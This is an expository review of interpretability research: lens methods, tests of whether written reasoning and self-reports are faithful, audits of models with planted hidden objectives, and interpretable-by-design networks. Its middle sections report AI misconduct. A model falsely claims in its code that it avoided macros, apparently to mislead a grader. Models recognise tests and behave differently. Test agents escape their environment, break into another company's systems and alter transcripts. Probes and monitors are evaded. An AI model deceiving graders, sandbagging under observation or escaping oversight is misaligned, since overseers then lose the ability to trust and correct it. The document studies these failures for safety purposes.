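In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs no describing model. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers compute how a tiny change in the residual stream would change the final vector at that position and every later one. They average the results over 1,000 prompts:

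J = average of ∂(final vector) ÷ ∂(activation vector at this layer)

J is a table of numbers that converts an activation h into an estimate of its average effect on the final vector. The model's output weights then turn Jh into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging J over many prompts helps separate the model's general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one prompt.

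An older method, the logit lens, applies the output weights directly to h, as if all the layers used the same coordinates. Suppose the output directions for "web" and "spider" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the later layers usually swap the two numbers in the stream. For h = (2, 0), the logit lens gives "web" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0. The J-lens first converts h to (0, 2), so it gives "web" a score of 0 and "spider" a score of 2. In Claude, the two lenses agree in the last few layers, but the J-lens gives readable results earlier in the network.

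The researchers tested these readings by editing the activations behind them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the readings from the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging the activation's "spider" and "ant" components changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model worked out the animal first, and that the swaps did not work merely because the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8".

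Gurnee and colleagues also estimated each intermediate concept's direction without the lens. They then split that direction into a part that a few J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the J-lens part fixed.

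The lens uses only the studied model's weights, so it can't fill gaps with another model's knowledge. However, a person still has to interpret the list of words it produces, and it relies on an average over many prompts, which may not fit the prompt being examined. The basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

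The lens also misses information that the model uses but isn't ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue passages with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. Claude broke the lines at about the right place, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers instead asked for the line's length. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

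### Does written reasoning give the real reasons?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't replace these techniques, because the reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers put hints to the right answer into multiple-choice questions. Even when a model had evidently used the hint, its written reasoning often didn't mention it.

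Natural language autoencoders provide more recent examples. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it a task to complete without using macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations referred to this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, but the model never mentioned a grader in anything it wrote.

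Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions used for comparison, they flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

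The researchers couldn't directly check what the model believed about its situation, so they tested whether the measure rose and fell when it should. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 sets of tests, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the measure, and subtracting that direction lowered it. The percentages themselves mean little. For example, on one test the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the method detected them, probably because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response.

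Written reasoning can still help expose lies, as it did in the responses that Cooney and colleagues selected. A monitor that relies on such text will miss whatever a model works out without writing it down, and larger models may be able to work out more this way. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers, but the output contained only the sentence. Larger Claude models tended to do better at such silent tasks. This doesn't establish that newer models leave more of their reasoning unwritten than older ones did, and the sums are much simpler than the plans people would most want to detect.

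### Can a model report on itself?

Researchers can also ask the model about its own processing. To test whether its answers reflect its internal state, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. In some runs, they added the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning" while Claude processed the question. Claude named the word in most trials, and adding the direction didn't make it say the word earlier in its answer. Claude can therefore report on some of its activations, at least when researchers insert a strong signal that it has words for.

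The same experiment shows how such a report can mislead. When the researchers began Claude's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, without having inserted one, its most likely next word was "elephant". That word had already appeared in the lens while Claude processed the question, so the answer reflected something in the activations that nobody had implanted.

A model's reports can also differ from the information that guides its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" component of its activations with "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. To do this, it evidently used a second source of information about the language that the swap didn't affect.

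Asking a model about a concept can change what it has to report. When Claude read a passage in order to predict a past-tense verb, it chose the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked Claude when the events took place. A model that correctly names the tense when asked may therefore have put it into reportable form only because of the question.

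## Do explanations help people predict, audit and correct models?

Most of the tests described so far compare an explanation with the network it describes. Researchers can also test whether explanations are useful, for example by measuring whether people who have one predict a model's behaviour better than people who don't.

### Predicting a model's answers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people with some training in computer science or statistics to predict the answers of two kinds of classifier. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other used census data to predict whether a person had a high income. Participants studied examples with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to new inputs. Next they studied examples with explanations and tried again. They did not see explanations during the test, because an explanation can reveal the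 answer. For example, a list of positive words reveals that the model called a review positive. In a second kind of test, participants saw the model's answer to one input and predicted its answer to an edited version.

The researchers collected more than 2,000 predictions on five kinds of explanation and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME raised participants' accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points but had no clear effect on the film reviews. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case helped people predict the effect of edits. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

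*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study of image classifiers, with 1,150 participants. Some participants saw heat maps from attribution methods, and others saw only the pictures and the model's answers. Heat maps helped people predict the answers of a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background, and of one that sorted leaves by features most people don't know. They didn't help with a classifier trained on ImageNet, where the task was to understand its mistakes. One plausible reason is that knowing which part of a picture a network relied on is informative if it relied on the snow, but not if it relied on the right animal and still gave the wrong answer.

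### More trust, no more accuracy

An explanation can make people more willing to follow a model without making them better at judging when to follow it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

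Even a faithful explanation can make it harder for people to notice a model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked about 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Participants who saw a model with only two inputs, along with its weights, were best at predicting its output. But participants who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them.

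These results agree with a meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), which found that people did no better with an AI system's predictions and explanations than with its predictions alone. The studies mostly used simple classifiers and participants who had not built them, so they provide little evidence about whether an expert could learn something from an attribution graph with a week to study it.

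### Four teams and a planted objective

Developers often need to find a problem that nobody has described to them. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on accidental signals in the data, then checked whether attribution, concept vectors and lists of influential training examples would reveal this reliance. The methods did poorly when the user didn't know which signal to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like a slight blur. Attribution also sometimes pointed to a signal that the model didn't use.

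In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a subtler flaw in a language model. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors. The model also exploited the others, so it seemed to have learned the general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

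Four teams who knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong. Three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three identified the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal itself, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not identify the objective. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes the exercise as practical experience in using interpretability to find flaws, and notes that only some of the successful teams used interpretability productively.

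The result doesn't show how much the internals contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data, and the fourth team had neither. That data included documents that described the planted errors in plain English, but a real model's training data might not describe an accidental flaw.

### Looking inside compared with asking questions

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) separated these advantages by giving the same investigator one extra tool at a time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Many readily revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained the models not to, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for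 the rest.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and after writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool. Some of the overall results were:

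| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

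None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. The helper mattered more than the tools, which did no better than ordinary chat without it. The five tools that read or changed activations had a more limited benefit. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that learned from conversations, the average stayed at about 34%. Activation oracles and one form of steering were the most useful of the five, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any kind of model.

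The comparison put the tools that read activations at somewhat of a disadvantage. Sheshadri and colleagues applied them to 50 general prompts, so a loyalty that affects only questions about one country might never have shown up in the activations. The agent could give the prompting tools a hint, and they could then try many relevant situations. Some tools also produced accurate clues when the researchers tested them alone, but the agent used those tools too rarely, couldn't tell the clues from noise, or didn't turn the clues into the right guess. A more capable investigator might therefore get better results with the same tools.

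Newer techniques may also do better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents natural language autoencoders to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed the baselines and sometimes succeeded without the model's training data. The human teams that succeeded in 2025 had all been able to search that data.

### Neurons as detectors and controls

Sparse autoencoders, probes and most steering methods require additional training. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could do the same jobs without it. To find a detector for a particular kind of harmful text, they used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to look through the passages that activate each neuron most, automatic descriptions of each neuron, and the words that the J-lens associates with its output. Neither method needed labelled examples.

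Neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so their main advantage is that they don't need such examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model's behaviour about as well as the trained steering methods in the comparison.

They also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They used models with three kinds of planted problem: a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger, broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow task, and a trait that one model picks up from apparently unrelated text written by another. The changed neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The comparison requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which its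 developer will have but an outside auditor may not.

Developers sometimes try to correct a model by making it forget dangerous knowledge, training it until it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly forgotten how to carry out cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods whose effect extended to new questions seemed to work like a hidden switch. A developer who looked only at the lower test scores would have thought the correction had succeeded.

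### Assessing a model before release

The clearest case of interpretability changing a release assessment is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Henry's summary in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), the model never took the harmful action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. To find out how it would behave without that suspicion, the researchers computed directions that might represent the suspicion. They computed some of these using only the difference in activations between a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. They then steered the model by subtracting the directions from its activations.

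The model mentioned tests less often. It took the harmful action in 0% to 5% of cases in most settings, and in up to 8–9% with some directions. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the results.

Researchers disagree about what this means. Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had deliberately chosen the most ethical action to pass the test, and that steering revealed its misalignment. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Both readings predict more harmful actions when the model's suspicion is weaker, so the experiment can't show which is right. The 8% figure also isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, where nobody alters its activations.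 Even at its worst, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%. The experiment did show that the original score of zero depended partly on the model recognising the test, which the score alone could not reveal.

Anthropic's search for unwritten suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6, using natural language autoencoders, was also part of an assessment before release.

### Investigating what went wrong

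Researchers now also use interpretability to investigate some incidents. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team has put significant effort into studying cases where AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often need to establish what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation led to the decision.

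Other investigators have had to work without such evidence. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

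Henry argues that the model looked unreadable because nobody read it. The reports don't mention anyone at OpenAI examining the activations, which supports this claim but doesn't prove it. The incident is also weaker evidence for interpretability than it might seem, because OpenAI reported that its usual monitor, which reads written reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Activations can also mislead. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe caught none of the cases it was meant to detect, although causing this failure required access to the probe or control over the model's training.

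### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already lost hope of achieving that goal by July, when he explained to Rob Wiblin in an interview how partial understanding could still be useful. The interview's summary suggests that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help if other safety methods filled the gaps.

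Much of the team's argument is about how to tell whether research is making progress. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured success by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but they didn't know what a somewhat smaller error allowed people to do. They learned far more from practical tasks, including using probes to detect harmful requests, where the results were disappointing.

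The team now begins with a "proxy task", an objective test on which success would convince them that they had moved closer to their real goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying prompts, probes, steering and reading the model's reasoning first, and developing new methods only if these fail. The team uses the Sonnet 4.5 audit as its example of this approach. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that simple steering had worked better in that audit than more complex methods.

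The team accepts that reverse engineering might succeed with more time and investment. One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for, and that demanding practical results within ten years discourages such work. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The first reader's objection has some force, because practical tests favour methods that are already mature. But it doesn't address the team's complaint about sparse autoencoders, that nobody could tell whether the ambitious research was making progress.

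Anthropic's reasons, which Lindsey published on 3 December 2026, have more to do with urgency. The team had mainly aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how these work together. It now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate. Another is that reading a model's outputs may catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

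Anthropic had been more optimistic a year and a half earlier. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, its chief executive, Amodei, hoped for a kind of brain scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, and set the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The AuditBench results fall far short of that goal, even though the behaviours in its models had been planted and somebody knew how to describe them.

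### Potts's defence of the field

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answered the field's critics before either laboratory announced its change. Some critics think large networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that biologists study systems nobody designed and aren't discouraged, and that a network should be easier because it is a closed, deterministic system that people built. A network is certainly easier to experiment on, because researchers can record every activation and repeat any run, but that doesn't guarantee an explanation short enough for a person to use.

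Potts offers several counterexamples to other critics' claim that interpretability hasn't improved AI. Zeiler and Fergus used their visualisations to design a better image classifier in 2013. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, led to better versions of an alternative to the transformer. Studies of how transformers represent the position of each word helped enable them to handle very long texts. However, Potts counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes it easier to argue that interpretability has improved AI. Some of these examples show that studying networks closely is useful, but not that a full account of their concepts would be.

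On safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. When GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively in 2025, people noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. Neither step is publicly known to have involved analysing circuits or activations. Potts wrote that the field still had no safety success story. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which Anthropic published the following month, is a partial answer, because interpretability changed how people should read a safety test, though it didn't correct the model.

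If personally responsible for judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail. AuditBench supports these priorities for the models it covers, and the evidence that newer models leave more of their reasoning unwritten suggests that the tests may start to fail soon. Potts also advised the field to diversify away from AI safety and do deeper theoretical work, but both laboratories have since moved their teams closer to immediate safety problems.

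## Can networks be built so that no separate technique is needed?

The techniques described so far all explain a network after it has been trained. Designers could instead try to build a model that people can understand without a separate technique. They could choose a model simple enough to read, make a network compute with concepts that people have already named, or limit its connections so that each part does something simpler.

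### Where simple models are enough

Besides objecting in principle to explaining black boxes, Rudin argues on empirical grounds for doing without them. Rudin reports that deep networks often predict no better than short lists of rules or small linear models when the inputs are already meaningful, such as a person's age or number of past crimes, and the data is well prepared. The three rules that match COMPAS are one example. Rudin also argues that if many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple, which is a reason to expect more such examples.

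The case is weaker for photographs, sound and text, where a single pixel or sound sample means little. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) that deep networks overtook early models based on named concepts at recognising faces and animals. For images, Rudin recommends networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. These networks can be nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, but they learn which parts to compare, so somebody still has to check what the comparison responds to. Simple models remove the need for a separate technique mainly where people have already defined meaningful inputs.

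### A layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a deep network with a layer of named concepts in the middle. In one that Koh and colleagues trained on knee X-rays, the first part scores concepts such as "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint space", and the second part grades the patient's arthritis using only those scores. Training pushes each neuron in the concept layer towards a concept that radiologists have labelled, whereas the post hoc version fits concepts to a network that has already been trained.

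Suppose the second part computes

severity = 2 × narrowing + 1 × bone spurs

and an X-ray scores 0.5 for narrowing and 0.9 for bone spurs. The severity is 1.9. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image can set its score to 0, and the severity falls to 1.0. The radiologist has corrected the model and also learned how much its answer depended on the spur.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that the finished first part produces. In joint training, both parts learn together and minimise

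error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

A small λ lets the network distort the concepts if that improves the answer. The researchers compared the results with an ordinary network on the X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour:

| Model | Arthritis grade, typical error on a scale of 0 to 3 | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
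| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck therefore did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, but it raised the error rate on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. It could also make the network less reliant on accidental patterns. When the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds that matched the species in training but not in the test, the ordinary network got 63% wrong and the joint model 48%.

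Replacing two of the ten predicted X-ray concepts with their true values lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how well a real doctor would do. But in a joint model with a very small λ, replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error.

The main practical difficulty is labelling. Koh and colleagues had about 36,000 X-rays for which radiologists had already assessed the concepts, but in many fields nobody has collected such labels. Somebody also has to know in advance which concepts matter.

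### When a score carries more than its concept

A concept score can be accurate and still contain information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose two equally common species both have red wings. The true value of "red wing" is 1 for both, so a model given only that value would identify the species correctly half the time. A jointly trained network could score one species 0.9 and the other 0.7. Both scores round to 1, so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the second part of the network can tell the species apart by checking whether the score is above 0.8.

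Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as

leakage = model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts

or zero if the difference is negative. In the example, it is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. The example also shows how a correction can do harm. If a person looks at the wing and sets the score to 1, the model will always choose the first species, even for birds of the second species that it had identified correctly.

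Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for leakage in models trained on the same collection of bird photographs (CUB). They trained classifiers on the concepts a person had marked as present in each photograph. The best identified 37.5% of the birds, while a joint concept bottleneck model identified 73%. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a network may detect shades of colour that yes-or-no labels leave out.

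The usual training labels make the problem worse. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concepts, even if a photograph didn't show the relevant part. These labels agree with the ones for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network can therefore match every concept label by identifying the species and outputting that species' concepts. This weakens one of Koh and colleagues' arguments for built-in concepts, that their models misjudged only 3% of the bird concepts while linear probes on an ordinary network misjudged 9%. Their similar comparison on the X-rays is more convincing because radiologists labelled each image separately.

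To find out where the extra information came from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph could affect any one feature. They trained each network only to predict the species-level concept labels, then trained a linear classifier to identify the species from its scores:

| Area that each feature can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
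| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The networks differed in other ways, so the area may not explain all of the drop. Small patches also didn't guarantee that a score depended on the right evidence. When the networks were trained on species-level labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts came mostly from the bird's head, which is a good guide to its species. Training on labels for individual photographs greatly reduced this bias.

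One popular variant, the concept embedding model, gives each concept a whole vector as well as a score. When trained on the labels for individual photographs, it identified 67.5% of the birds, whereas a linear classifier given only the scores identified 52.2%. The model's answers evidently depended on information in the vectors that a person reading the scores would not see. In a version trained on species-level labels, blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a 0-to-1 scale.

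*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary. If a list of animal concepts omits "scales", a model restricted to that list can't reliably recognise reptiles. Leakage can supply the missing information, and Espinosa Zarlenga considers it benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly to corrections. Designers can encourage benign leakage by training the model to give the right answer after someone has corrected all its concepts.

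This defence of leakage is reasonable for someone who wants an accurate model they can correct, but it helps less with explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its scores, and replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. But whatever the list leaves out is an unnamed learned concept, and somebody would need another technique to identify it.

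### An exact explanation that reveals little

Another design builds the explanation into the final calculation. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, describe PiNets, which in the simplest case compute

prediction = constant + sum of (coefficient × pixel)

A deep network produces new coefficients for every image. Unlike the scores of a post hoc attribution method, these coefficients describe the last step exactly, but the network that produces them is still a black box. In one version, the model classified artificial images accurately, yet its coefficients picked out the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. Versions with a better-suited design highlighted the shapes at least as well as GradCAM before either method was fine-tuned. Building an explanation into a model can therefore guarantee that the prediction follows from the explanation, but not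 that people will learn anything from it.

### Language models with few connections

A language model must handle almost any subject, so listing its concepts in advance would be much harder. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead restricted the connections in small OpenAI models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many parts of the residual stream or combine many concepts.

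The researchers tested this on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. In another circuit, the model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and cause errors.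 The model failed on long lists as predicted, which is much stronger evidence for their explanation than a circuit diagram alone. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

The search for small circuits can also mislead. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the same kind of search could produce circuits for things the model doesn't do. One such circuit, with about 30 nodes, completed "when leo went to the woods" with "is", and the same sentence about Rita with "when", more than 95% of the time.

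In a more realistic test, a model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only pairs of one male and one female name. Many of the circuits chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name, so they failed when both names had the same gender. The whole model was right in 81% of those cases, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. Drori attributes the circuits' failure to the search rather than to sparse training. Drori also set the parts left out of each circuit to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

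In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights so that they didn't have to choose tasks. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and if restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. On ten new samples of text, rules reliably passed for 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori had trained on stories. The figures were 1.5% for an ordinary model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. Sparse training helps, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short explanation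 that passes this test.

Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) set 70% or 90% of a vision transformer's weights to zero and found that its circuits took up at least as large a share of the remaining weights as they had of the original ones.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered zero weights inefficiently. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* presents this improvement as a sign that models could be both capable and interpretable. But the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions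 of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a leading model.

### The Sparse Transformer

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricts the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Each MLP layer of its five-layer language model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the strongest activations can contribute at each token. An earlier design, SoLU, only discouraged neurons from being active together, which could hide that a neuron was polysemantic.

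A language model's descriptions of 100 of these neurons correctly predicted whether new texts would activate them 86.6% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Descriptions of neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well scored 60.5%. The score was 66.7% for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons as the sparse one, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than width.

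Sparsity makes predictions worse, but extra neurons can compensate. Across 35 models, the researchers found that

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, and K is the number allowed to be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. Compared with a model that has no limit on active neurons, the cost is higher: the equally accurate ordinary model had only 1,024 neurons per layer. The formula also comes from very small models, so it may not hold for larger ones.

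For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of no more than 50 neurons could give the right word at least 95% of its usual probability. The median circuit size was 12 neurons. But some of these circuits were far from complete. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but without them the model still gave the word about 90% of its usual probability.

The model can also be used to test other techniques, because each MLP layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors. Researchers can check whether a sparse autoencoder finds those vectors in a model that processes real text. Korznikov and colleagues gave the autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match was only 0.465. A transcoder reached 0.709, and it still did better when the researchers set a number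 of active features that didn't match the layer's. This favours transcoders for tracing computation, though they also fell well short of recovering the true vectors.

In another experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each new neuron mixed contributions from about 150 of the original ones, and one combined body parts with expressions of time. This shows that compression can create polysemantic neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, but not that ordinary training does, because an ordinary network doesn't learn by imitating a sparse one.

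### Who labels the parts?

A sparse network's neurons still come without labels. Korznikov and colleagues used a language model to describe theirs, while Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits chosen because they looked simple. But these networks can be interpreted without a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, and the compact circuits that Arora and colleagues found suggest that ordinary language models may not always need one either.

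Sparse models can also serve as a separate explanation technique. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, having to train a special model is a downside that the researchers accept to get clean circuits. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. Here researchers use the sparse model to explain a network that people would use in practice, so they still have to check that the two work in the same way.

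A transformer can come with reliable labels for its parts if a person writes its algorithm. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention Tracr, which converts a program into a transformer's weights, so the programmer knows what the parts do. But such a network doesn't learn its concepts from data, and learning from data is what makes deep learning useful when nobody knows how to write the program. Concept bottleneck models do learn from data and have labels from the start, but Saralajew and colleagues needed probes and blurred photographs to check whether those labels were true.
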